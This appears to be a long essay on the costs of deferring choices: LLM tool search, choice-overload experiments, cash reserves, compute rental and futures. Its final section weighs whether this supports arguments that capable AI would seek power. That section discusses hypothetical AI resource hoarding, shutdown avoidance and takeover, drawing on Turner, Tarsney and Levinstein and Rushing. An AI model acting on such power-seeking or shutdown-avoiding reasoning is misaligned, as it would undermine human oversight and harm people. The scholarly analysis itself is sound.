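The newer Claude model gained about 9 points from searching, and the older one gained 25. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but better models may need a short list less. A short list would still save them tokens. According to Anthropic's documentation, accuracy starts to fall at 30 to 50 loaded tools, and Anthropic now turns tool search on by default. Tool search is less useful with fewer than ten tools, since searching takes time.

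*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a much larger library at Alibaba Cloud. On a public set of tools, a model that loaded every description chose the right tool 92.4 per cent of the time when there were 15 tools and 78.2 per cent when there were 640. With 752 or more of Alibaba's own tools, the descriptions no longer fitted into the model's input. A model that first searched for a shortlist of 15 chose correctly from 3,616 tools 81.6 per cent of the time. In a separate test with 372 tools, choosing from a shortlist took an average of 6.2 seconds and 21,000 tokens, compared with 55.7 seconds and 506,000 tokens when choosing from all of them.

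The amount of text in a long list does not fully explain why models make mistakes when choosing from it. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, tested this by adding irrelevant text instead of options. In one task, models had to pick the passage that would help answer a question. Adding 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text did not lower the accuracy of any of three smaller models, while going from 5 passages to 160 lowered it by between 8 and 59 percentage points. On a medical task, irrelevant text did some harm, but not enough to account for all the mistakes the models made with long lists.

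GPT-5.4 did better than the smaller models on the medical task, but it also got worse as the list of diagnoses grew. It picked the right diagnosis 98.5 per cent of the time from 5 options, 77.5 per cent from 160 and 49 per cent from 640. That last result is still far better than guessing, which would be right about once in 640 attempts. Lin and colleagues also found that the smaller models chose options near the top of a long list too often. With 160 diagnoses, between 46 and 81 per cent of their answers came from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly.

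Asking a model to reason step by step made it more accurate but did not stop its accuracy from declining. Comparing the options in stages helped more. Lin and colleagues divided 160 options into small groups, had a model pick a winner from each, and then compared the winners, which raised its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. This takes more computation than a single pass through the list, so an agent that cannot find a shortlist may have to either do the extra work or accept more mistakes.

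Searching can also miss things that an agent needs. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that lengthening the shortlist from 10 candidates to 100 makes it almost certain to include something useful, but lowers accuracy by 10 to 16 points and uses ten times as many tokens.

A longer shortlist may not help when one tool depends on another. At Alibaba Cloud, a user must set up a network before creating a load balancer, which shares traffic among servers, but a search for "load balancer" may not find the network tools. Li and colleagues found that a single search of 3,616 tools returned everything a request required only 24.5 per cent of the time. Letting the model search again raised this to 56.1 per cent. They reached 100 per cent by working out in advance which tools depend on which others and automatically adding the missing ones to the shortlist.

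The system at Alibaba Cloud can reuse some of its earlier work because users often make similar requests. Li and colleagues sorted the requests in one sample into 224 kinds, and the ten most common kinds made up 80 per cent of the requests. By storing the shortlists for recent requests, they cut the average waiting time by up to 60 per cent.

These results are good evidence that an agent can have thousands of options and still compare only a few at a time. They are less informative about money, because each tool has a fixed purpose. An agent that picks the wrong tool can also often try another, whereas a traveller who spends her forty euros on the wrong ticket cannot spend them again.

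### Experiments on people

People often put off a choice because it is difficult, even when waiting has a downside. In *Choice Under Conflict* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine passing a shop holding a one-day sale. They could buy a CD player or wait until they learned more about the models.

| On offer | Bought the Sony | Bought the Aiwa | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
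| A popular Sony at a sale price of $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| The same Sony, and a top-of-the-line Aiwa at a sale price of $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| The same Sony, and an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Twice as many people waited when the second player was a good alternative as when it was a poor one, so the number of players does not explain these results. People seem to have waited because they could not decide between a lower price and higher quality. By waiting they kept their money but lost the sale price, and unless they learned something useful they would face the same decision later. Some people who hold on to their money may therefore be avoiding a hard choice, with no plan for making it easier.

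In the best-known experiment on long lists of options, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting stall with either 6 or 24 jams in a Californian grocery shop. Ortoleva recounts that 30 per cent of the customers who stopped at the stall bought jam when there were 6 kinds, but only 3 per cent did when there were 24. Customers who found 24 jams too many could have tasted any six and ignored the rest, but few seem to have done so.

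A laboratory experiment by Salgado, which Ortoleva also describes, comes closer to measuring whether ignoring options is difficult. Participants had to choose one lottery from a list, but could first have a computer cut the list to five at random, without seeing which five would remain. When the list had 50 lotteries, 48 per cent accepted; when it had 25, 32 per cent did. Participants could instead have looked at any five lotteries they liked and ignored the rest, which would have been at least as good, so those who accepted apparently preferred to have the extra options taken away.

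Later experiments have often failed to find any harm from long lists. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants, in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010). The average effect was almost zero, at 0.02 on a scale where researchers usually call 0.2 small. But results varied widely. In some experiments, people with more options were less satisfied or less likely to choose anything, and in others the reverse was true.

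*Choice overload* (2015), by Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman, tried to explain this variation using 99 results from 7,202 participants. It found that long lists are more likely to cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult (because time is short, for example), when people are unsure what they want, and when they mean to choose something rather than just browse. The harm from long lists was clear once the analysis accounted for these conditions. Large effects in opposite directions can therefore average out to zero.

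Putting off a decision improves some of these conditions and worsens others. By the time the traveller's bus breaks down, she knows what she wants and has only three ways to get it, but she is in a hurry and can no longer put off choosing. Someone spending a bonus at leisure has plenty of time, but may have no clear idea of what to buy and thousands of things to consider. The experiments give more reason to worry about the person with the bonus if she feels she has to find the best use for it than if she is content with the first good one.

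Most of this research compares long lists with short ones. It does not test whether people who dislike long lists also prefer to choose late, as such people do in Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model. In 2015 Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no evidence on how common it is to have both preferences. They also noted that some people decide early just to get a decision over with. Such a person would see an unassigned reserve as an unfinished task.

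## What it costs to hold money, credit and computing power

Someone who puts off a spending decision needs something to hold in the meantime. This is usually money, but a company might arrange a line of credit, and an AI developer might buy chips. The table compares these with energy, which nearly every activity needs but which can be hard to store.

| | Money | Credit line | Computing power | Energy |
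|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | Almost anything for sale | The same, within the lender's terms | Many computing tasks | Heat, light, transport and machinery |
| Divisibility | To the cent | Often a minimum loan | By chip and hour, but large jobs need many linked chips | Very fine |
| Storability | Keeps for years | Lasts until the agreement ends | Chips keep, unused hours don't | Fuel keeps well, electricity needs a battery |
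| Decay | Inflation | None, but the lender charges a fee | Better chips make old ones less valuable | Batteries lose some of what they store |
| Depends on | Sellers and banks | The lender | Electricity, software and often a cloud company | A fuel supplier or the grid |

### Money and promises of money

If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a banknote kept for ten years loses about a quarter of its purchasing power. Money on deposit may earn enough interest to make up for that loss. The larger cost is usually what the holder could have earned by investing in something harder to sell.

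A *credit line* avoids most of this cost. It is a lender's promise to lend up to an agreed limit whenever the borrower asks. Suppose a company might suddenly need $1 million for a year. It earns 8 per cent on money in its own business and 4 per cent on a safe deposit, so keeping the million on deposit costs it $40,000 a year. A credit line might cost $3,000 a year, plus 10 per cent interest on anything borrowed. Compared with keeping the deposit, the credit line leaves the company $37,000 better off in a year when it borrows nothing and $23,000 worse off in a year when it borrows the full amount.

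If emergencies come one year in ten, the credit line saves an average of $31,000 a year compared with holding cash, as long as the lender pays. If the lender refuses in one emergency out of five, or about once in fifty years, cash is the better choice only if a refusal would leave the company more than about $1.6 million worse off. A refusal could easily cost that much for a company that would go bankrupt without the money.

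Banks are also most likely to refuse credit when a borrower is doing badly. Amir Sufi found in *Bank Lines of Credit in Corporate Finance* (2009) that banks often require borrowers to maintain their cash flow, and restrict access to credit for those that don't. A company whose sales have collapsed may therefore lose its credit line just when it needs to borrow.

### Why computing power is hard to keep

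Most AI computing runs on *graphics processing units* (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. They can train AI models, run them for users or simulate the weather. Owners can't store unused computing time and sell it later, as they can with oil and copper, according to *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

An owner of computing power can rent out the hours it doesn't need, which turns part of its reserve into money. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, an account of the rental market by a semiconductor research firm, mentions renters who sublet parts of their clusters. At $2.35 an hour, the rate it gives for Nvidia's H100 chip in March 2026, someone who leaves 1,000 chips idle half the time gives up about $28,000 a day in rent.

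Chips also lose value as better ones arrive. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. If the price of a used chip followed this trend, it would fall by 55 per cent in two years. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell.

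Rents have moved differently. According to SemiAnalysis, the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although many people had expected it to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that cloud companies post for renting chips without a long contract. The median hourly prices were as follows.

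| Chips released | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Earlier | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The mix of chips on offer changed over the two years, so the first row partly reflects the arrival of more powerful models. The oldest chips lost value, but those from 2020 to 2023, which include the H100, rented for more in 2026 than two years before. A shortage can evidently raise the price of older chips for a while, even as better ones arrive.

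The hourly cost of owning a chip depends heavily on how long it stays useful, which the owner doesn't know in advance. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2025 at $26,000, which works out to about 49 cents an hour over six years or 99 cents over three. Neither figure includes electricity, the rest of the server or interest. SemiAnalysis says financial analysts used to criticise companies for assuming six years, but reports that some customers have since renewed H100 contracts until 2028. Those renewals support the longer estimate, though SemiAnalysis also helps to arrange such rentals and so has some interest in an active market.

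A holder that competes with others may care about its share of the world's computing power as well as the number of chips it has. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, an organisation with 1 per cent of capacity that bought nothing would have had 0.38 per cent a year later, even if all its chips still worked. Capacity for running AI agents grew faster, by 4.6 times. A falling share doesn't matter to a holder that only needs its chips to finish a particular job.

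Hardware is also less general-purpose than a count of chips suggests, so choosing which chips to buy partly decides how they will be used. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, but an AI model with 70 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes for the parameters alone. The model must therefore be split between at least two H100s that constantly exchange data, and if the connection between them is slow, they sit idle much of the time. SemiAnalysis says that some large models run best on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a system that links 72 chips closely together, while H100s can still be the best value for training.

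### Owning, reserving and renting later

A buyer of chips can use them for as long as they work, but takes on the risk that they become obsolete. Renting them on a contract of a year or more moves much of that risk to the provider, though the customer pays whether or not it uses them. Keeping money to rent chips later leaves open which chips to use and whether to compute at all, but it depends on chips being available to rent at that time.

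In early 2026, GPUs were often unavailable to rent at short notice. SemiAnalysis found that providers had sold out of every type of GPU they offered without a contract. Half the providers it asked for a cluster of 64 H100s or the similar H200s had none left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. Providers of short-term rentals rarely change their prices, so when demand rises, the listed price may still look affordable even though no GPUs are available.

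Suppose that in October 2025 a provider had offered a developer 64 H100s for a year from the following March, at the October rate of $1.70 an hour each. Booking them would have cost about $953,000. Waiting and then renting at the March rate of $2.35 would have cost about $1,318,000. If the developer could not sublet the chips and thought it had less than a 72 per cent chance of needing them, waiting would still have been cheaper on average, even if it had known exactly how much the price would rise. This assumes that it could have found 64 chips in March. If it could have sublet the chips at the March rate, booking would have made a profit even if it never used them.

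AI companies increasingly book computing power in advance. SemiAnalysis reports that large AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, and that smaller ones have begun to sign for more than four years and pay over 20 per cent upfront. These contracts make their access to chips more certain but leave them less free to change their plans.

Futures could protect a developer against price rises while leaving it free to decide later whether to rent. A *future* is a contract that fixes a price today for a later date. CME Group (2026), which runs several American futures exchanges, announced plans to start trading two compute futures on 5 October, based on the rents of the H100 chip and the newer B200. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month's use of one chip (CME Group, *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts*, 2026). A developer that expected to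 need 64 H100s for a month could buy 64 contracts. If the rent then rose by 65 cents an hour, the contracts would pay it about $30,000, enough to cover the increase.

The contracts would pay cash and deliver no computing time, so a developer might collect the $30,000 and still find no chips to rent. They would also track a developer's own rent only roughly. According to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026), rents vary by chip, location and contract terms, and many large customers negotiate privately.

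American regulators have delayed CME's compute futures twice. They worry that a few suppliers dominate the market and could influence its prices, and that prices in private deals are hard to check. 金融界 reports that trading is unlikely to begin before early 2027. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product.

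### When the holder is large or everyone sells

Dollars are interchangeable, but a million of them may not buy a million times as much as one, because large purchases can raise the price. Suppose a market has plenty of chips for rent at $2 an hour, but each additional thousand rented raises the price of all of them by 10 cents. Someone with $20 an hour to spend can rent ten chips. Someone with $10,000 an hour might expect to rent 5,000, but that would raise the price to $2.50, so she can afford only about 4,140, at $2.41 each.

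Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, a single long-term contract often covers a cluster of 24,000 to 48,000 chips or more. An organisation that needs that many can't rely on the posted price of one chip to estimate how much computing power its money will buy.

Many small holders acting at once affect prices as one large holder does. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and investors around the world rushed to sell risky securities and buy safe ones. Long-Term Capital Management, an American investment fund, had begun the year with about $4.8 billion of its own money and more than $120 billion of assets, most of them bought with borrowed money, so a 4 per cent fall in their value was enough to wipe out the fund's own money. It lost $1.8 billion in August alone, and in September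 fourteen banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion to prevent its collapse.

Krishnamurthy (2009), in *Amplification Mechanisms in Liquidity Crises*, notes that the default affected markets that seemed unrelated to Russia, including the one for American mortgage securities. His model explains how forced sales can spread losses this way. Lenders require an investor to put up a certain amount of her own money for each unit of an asset she holds. Suppose the asset costs 100, she has borrowed 80 to buy one unit, and lenders require 20 per unit. If the price falls to 95, she has only 15 of her own left. That supports three-quarters of a unit, so she must sell a quarter. Her sale and others like it might push the price down to 90, and then she has to sell a quarter of what remains.

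If the investor had borrowed only 50, the price could fall to 70 before she had to sell anything. In a crisis, an investor's debts may therefore matter more than how easily she could have sold her assets a month earlier. Someone who holds cash and owes nothing doesn't have to sell, and can buy assets from investors who must.

An investor who isn't forced to sell still has to decide when to sell. Bolton, Santos and Scheinkman (2009), in *Outside and Inside Liquidity*, study investors who can meet a need for money either from a cash reserve or by selling assets. When an investor sells during a crisis, buyers can't tell whether she needs the money or knows that the asset is bad. The longer she has waited, the more she is likely to know about the asset, so the less buyers will pay.

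Suppose an investor could sell an asset for 95 during a crisis. If she waits, there is an 80 per cent chance that the crisis will pass and she will get 100, but otherwise she will have to sell for 60. Waiting is then worth 92 on average, so she should sell now. If the worst price were 80 instead, waiting would be worth 96, so she should wait. Investors may therefore have good reason to wait and still end up selling at a much lower price.

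In this model, everyone can be better off when investors plan to sell late. The late sellers keep less cash and put more into productive projects, while other investors, who don't mind waiting for returns, keep cash to buy what they sell. Bolton and colleagues conclude that a rule forcing banks to hold more cash would do harm in their model. Cash reserves make their holders safer, but their cost includes the projects the cash could have funded.

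### Why companies hold so much cash

In *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?* (2009), Thomas Bates, Kathleen Kahle and René Stulz examined American companies other than banks and utilities. In 1980 the average company held 10.5 per cent of its assets as cash or securities it could sell quickly. By 2006 it held 23.2 per cent, enough to repay all its debts.

Bates, Kahle and Stulz attribute much of the increase in companies' cash holdings to riskier income. Companies also held smaller inventories and spent more on research than before. A laboratory may need years of funding before it has anything to sell, and a company can't easily dismiss its scientists and rehire them when money returns. Krishnamurthy describes a similar idea from several economists, that companies hold liquid assets as insurance against times when outsiders won't lend them enough for good projects.

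Companies hold much of this cash for a known purpose, such as two years of research spending. The growth in corporate cash is therefore good evidence that companies value being able to pay, but weaker evidence that they value leaving the use of money undecided.

Companies may have other reasons for holding cash abroad. In *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash* (2019), Michael Faulkender, Kristine Hankins and Mitchell Petersen separated American companies' domestic and foreign cash and found that low foreign taxes explained much of the growth in the foreign cash. For many years, American companies owed further tax when they brought foreign profits home, so leaving the money abroad was partly a way to put off that tax.

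Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that spare cash encourages waste. Managers often gain from running a larger company, even when shareholders would be better off if the company paid the money out. Jensen's main example was the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. Oil companies took in far more money than they could spend well, and many kept exploring for oil at a loss or bought businesses they knew little about. Jensen thought debt could help, because regular repayments leave managers with less money to waste.

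Bates, Kahle and Stulz found no consistent evidence that such conflicts between managers and shareholders caused the increase in cash after 1980, though this does not show that managers spent the cash well. Jensen's objection is also relevant to deferral in general. A person who saves her own money will probably decide how to use it with her own interests in mind, but a company's shareholders leave that decision to somebody else.

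Some companies still hold enormous reserves. Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett led for decades, reported holding about $382 billion in cash and short-term government debt at the end of September 2025. Each percentage point of return it gives up on this sum costs it about $3.8 billion a year. Buffett has also said that few American companies are large enough to make a real difference to Berkshire, which limits what it can usefully buy.

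The companies building AI have done the opposite. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that by the third quarter the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These companies evidently expect to lose more by waiting than by committing too early. Whether they are right will depend partly on how long the chips remain useful.

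### A rival that does not wait

The loss from waiting is larger when a rival reinvests what it earns. Suppose two companies start with 100 euros each. One invests immediately, earns 20 per cent a year and reinvests it. The other keeps its money in a deposit at 4 per cent until it learns of a use in which each euro achieves as much as 1.5 of the rival's. After that, both grow at the same rate.

| Year in which the holder invests | Rival has | Holder has, counted at 1.5 times |
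|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 156 |
| 2 | 144 | 162 |
| 3 | 173 | 169 |

The holder comes out ahead if it learns of the better use within two years, and behind if it takes three. In general, if the better use is *k* times as valuable, the rival earns *g* a year and the reserve earns *r*, waiting starts to lose after

*T* = ln *k* / ln[(1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)] years.

With the reserve earning 4 per cent, the limits in years are as follows.

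| Rival's return | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 12.4 | 41.1 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.8 | 16.1 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

Because the rival's lead compounds, even very valuable information is not worth a long wait. If the rival earns 50 per cent a year, learning how to use money ten times as well makes up for only about six years of delay. The formula also holds only if the rival can't switch its investments to the better use once someone discovers it. If it could switch at no cost, the holder would never have been ahead.

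Few investments earn 20 per cent for ever. If the rival runs out of good projects after three years and then earns 4 per cent like everyone else, its lead stops growing at a factor of 1.54. The holder can then wait as long as it likes for a use at least 1.54 times as good. So the danger of waiting depends on both the rival's return and how long the rival can keep reinvesting at that return.

An average return also hides how much rivals differ. Suppose each rival starts with 100 and has an even chance every year of gaining 50 per cent or losing 10 per cent, which averages 20 per cent. After three years, the holder with 169 will be ahead of half of them on average, but one in eight will have had three good years and will have about 338, twice as much. If the largest company takes most of the market, being ahead of half the rivals won't help the holder much.

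### Deciding how to hold a reserve

Holding a reserve also requires decisions about how to keep it. The American government insures bank deposits up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so a company with $10 million would need forty banks to insure it all in ordinary accounts. It could buy government debt instead, but it would have to choose when the debt would fall due and sell some if it needed cash sooner. Someone who owns computer chips has to find a building with enough electricity, guard and repair the machines, and decide what to do with them when they are idle.

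The holder can turn some of these decisions into rules. In *A Model of the Demand for Money by Firms* (1966), Merton Miller and Daniel Orr worked out when a company should move money between a cash account and investments if its balance rises and falls unpredictably. It should do nothing until the balance reaches an upper or lower limit, and then bring it back to a target. If the lower limit is zero, the target is

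*z* = (3*b*σ²/4*i*)^(1/3),

where *b* is the cost of each transfer, σ² is the daily variance of the balance and *i* is the daily interest rate. The upper limit is three times the target.

Suppose a transfer costs $50, the balance typically changes by about $10,000 a day, and investments earn 4 per cent a year more than the cash account. The target is then about $32,000 and the upper limit about $97,000, and the company would transfer money about every three weeks on average. If each transfer cost $400 because a manager had to spend half a day on it, the limits would double and transfers would be a quarter as frequent. A holder whose decisions are expensive should therefore keep more cash and review it less often.

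Such rules work the same way whatever the money is eventually for, which saves effort and lets the holder hire someone else to apply them. But someone still has to notice when a rule no longer fits. If a company doubles its sales, its balance may change by $20,000 a day, and by the formula its limits should then be about 59 per cent higher. A developer that leases computing power has to compare chips and prices again whenever the lease ends. It does this less often with a five-year lease than with a one-year lease, but may end up paying for chips it would no longer choose.

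## Whether deferred choice supports the case that capable AI would seek power

Applied to the debate over whether capable AI systems would seek power, the argument for deferral runs as follows:

1. General-purpose resources help an agent achieve many different goals.
2. An agent can acquire and hold them while comparing only a few alternatives.
3. Holding them and choosing a use later cost the agent less than it gains from them.
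4. So the cost of choosing does not remove the agent's reason to accumulate them.

The conclusion removes only one reason to doubt that AI systems would accumulate resources. Someone could accept it and still expect them not to, perhaps because the systems would care about the people who lost out. Writers on AI risk have mostly examined whether resources help with many goals, and have given much less attention to the drawbacks of holding resources or the effort of choosing among their uses.

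### Whether resources help with most goals

Turner and colleagues study an agent that moves between a fixed number of situations, called states, and receives a reward that depends on which state it is in. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They ask what optimal policies have in common when nobody knows which states give rewards.

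*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a counting method, which it illustrates with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
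| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases because it leaves two endings open. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Roughly, if the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after another, then at least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards favour the first action as favour the second. They also show that agents that maximise their average reward over the long run tend to avoid shutdown, since an agent in the shutdown state can't go anywhere else.

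None of this proves that an agent would stockpile money or computer chips. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents that care enough about the distant future would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also give an example in which the action that leads to more power is best only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most rewards.

The theorems also assume that the agent has an optimal policy, so they leave out the difficulty of finding one. An appendix to the paper describes an agent that can't find one. The agent can easily reach either of two endings by going left. There are three endings on the right, but it can reach two of them only by picking one particular action for each from a list of 10^(10^10). If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of three endings averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so an agent that knew every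 action would have more power on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly discover only one ending there, worth 1/2 on average, so it has more power on the left.

An agent with limited computation benefits only from the uses it can find for a resource. Money's uses are easy to find because sellers advertise what they have and what it costs. A warehouse of unlabelled chemicals might have more possible uses than the money its owner paid for it, but be worth much less to someone who isn't a chemist.

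Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to agents that don't choose optimally, provided that changing their settings, such as their rewards, can redirect them from one outcome to another. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player has to leave the first room to find most of the treasure. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never gets out of that room whatever the rewards, so it shows no tendency to seek the wider range of options outside. But suppose an algorithm can explore three more rooms, and the first room contains only a key while one of the others contains a sword. It stays if keys are worth more than swords and leaves if the values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to redirect, and therefore to seek power more often. If so, the difficulty of finding options holds back weak agents more than strong ones.

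Counting possible rewards may reveal little about the agents people actually build. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person was close to becoming one. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

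Thorstad also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour entering Dreamland and never leaving. A sensible agent would presumably see little difference between those states. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument that it would avoid shutdown relies on that number. Similarly, the number of things a reserve could buy is a poor guide to how useful it is. Forty euros that could buy any of a thousand nearly identical umbrellas are not much more useful than forty euros that could buy one.

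Tarsney relies less on counting and more on comparing the probabilities with which an agent could bring about different outcomes. If one position lets the agent improve on another "in every direction", almost any agent will prefer it, whatever its final goals, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might improve an agent's position in this way, but says this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

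Most positions are not better than others in every respect, and Tarsney compares two to prove that they can't all be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table gives the chance of a satisfactory outcome for two agents.

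| | Can rule out one outcome | Can triple one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent satisfied by nine of the ten | 100% | 92% |
| Agent satisfied by only one | 11% | 25% |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can say which position gives an agent more power without knowing which kind of agent it is. Extra money avoids this difficulty because an agent can always leave it unspent, but only if the agent gives up nothing to get it.

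Tarsney makes an exception for absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would find that attractive unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal in trying to get it. If AI systems have to live among many strong rivals, as people do, Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power may not help much in predicting how they will behave.

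Levinstein and Rushing distinguish three senses of power. The one they expect an AI with goals to seek is the ability to achieve its own goal when circumstances change. Whether it would also seek control over things that matter to humanity depends on the goal. For example, money is useful for many purposes but wouldn't much help someone who wants to become a monk. A mathematician would cross the street for $10 million but might not want to spend much of her life getting rich. Levinstein and Rushing put the chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25 per cent.

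General-purpose resources therefore help with a great many goals, especially when they are easy to get. This supports the case that capable AI would seek power, but the support is weaker for very large amounts of resources and for resources that an agent could get only by giving up something else.

### The planning that power requires

An agent can put off deciding how to use its money, but it must still work out how to get it. Levinstein and Rushing argue that an agent seeking power must be able to distinguish the world as it is from the world it wants, judge how easily its plans could fail, work backwards from its goal to the conditions that have to hold first, and break those conditions into smaller ones. For example, a traveller needs transport to reach the airport on time. A bus or taxi depends on traffic, which depends on roadworks and the time of day, while a train depends on track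 maintenance.

Someone with a specific purpose may have less planning to do than someone who wants money in general. A person who needs a ladder for one afternoon can borrow one from a neighbour, which is much easier than earning the money to buy one. But people can reuse a good way of making money. A worker with a steady job can add to her savings every month without working out again how to earn them, and an AI system that already sold its services could do the same.

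Putting off decisions about how to use resources helps an agent least with the kinds of power-seeking that worry people most, because gaining resources takes the most planning when the agent tries something new or meets resistance. Stealing a large sum or seizing control of a government would take far more thought than saving part of a salary, and the agent would have to do most of that thinking beforehand.

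Some kinds of power also force their holder to make decisions immediately. Levinstein and Rushing think most people would accept an easy $10 million but many would avoid becoming president of the United States. The presidency would distract someone who wanted to play professional baseball, and would be unpleasant for anyone who dislikes media attention. The president also has bills to sign and crises to deal with, whether or not he or she has decided what to do with the office. Similarly, someone who takes over a factory with 200 workers has to tell them what to make and find the money for their wages. If she puts off these decisions, the workers may leave. Holding territory that other people want can be just as demanding.

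The holder can delegate much of this work. A shareholder may own part of a hundred companies without deciding how they operate, and a new ruler can leave existing laws and officials in place. But somebody has to choose the managers and check what they do, and the managers gain some control of their own. An agent that dislikes making decisions thus has more reason to accumulate money than authority over people. Authority over people is closer to what critics of AI development fear.

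### Renting instead of hoarding

An agent that can rent what it needs has little reason to own large amounts of it. Suppose a job requires 1,000 hours of computing on a chip that rents for $2 an hour. The agent needs $2,000, or perhaps $4,000 in case the price doubles. A further million dollars would hardly improve its chance of finishing the job, but the agent would have to earn the money, protect it and account for it. If the agent cares only about finishing the job, this extra work soon outweighs the benefit of having more money.

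The limit disappears if the goal has no natural end. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use another chip. But even this AI might not try to seize chip factories, according to Levinstein and Rushing. It might do better to make sure there is an economy that can produce chips, improve their design and recover from disasters. It would then leave many decisions about mining, manufacturing and transport to others. An AI without a body might also want people around to trade with.

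Renting works only while suppliers are willing and able to provide what the agent needs. Chips sometimes sell out, and a supplier can cancel an account. Levinstein and Rushing accept that taking over might be among an AI's best options if it thought people threatened its survival, or if it needed huge quantities of a material that people also need.

Being able to rent is therefore a good reason to doubt that an agent with a limited job and reliable suppliers would hoard resources such as chips. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the agent would hold money, since it has to pay the rent, so the agent might want a moderate sum in the bank and no chips.

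### When thinking is cheap and when it is expensive

A defender of deferral can argue that the effort of choosing a use for resources won't deter an agent from gathering them, because the effort is either too small to matter or can mostly be put off. This argument works in some cases, such as the following invented one. Some extra resources would be worth 10 to an agent, and acquiring them takes two hours of thought. Choosing a use takes another ten hours if the agent does it immediately. If the agent waits, choosing takes only three hours on average, because events rule out most of the possible uses, but it loses 1 of the 10 by holding the resources in the meantime.

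| Cost of an hour's thought | Net gain if it decides now | Net gain if it decides later | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.4 | 8.75 | Acquire and decide now |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.5 | Acquire and decide later |
| 1 | −2 | 4 | Acquire and decide later |
| 2 | −14 | −1 | Acquire nothing |

The third row supports the defender. An agent that had to decide immediately would leave the resources alone, while one that can wait has a reason to gather them. In the last row, the penalty for thinking is so high that even waiting doesn't help, because the agent still has to plan how to get the resources and eventually choose a use. Deferral therefore weakens the deterrent effect of having to choose but doesn't remove it. Gathering is worthwhile when the penalty for an hour's thought is below a certain limit, and deferral raises that limit from about 0.83 to 1.8.

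The reply also relies on the assumption that thinking reduces the payoff by the same amount now and later. An AI system might have spare computing power now but none during a later emergency. If an hour's thought reduces the payoff by 0.5 now but by 3 later, deciding now still brings a net gain of 4, while deciding later brings a net loss of 1. Such an agent should plan while it has time.

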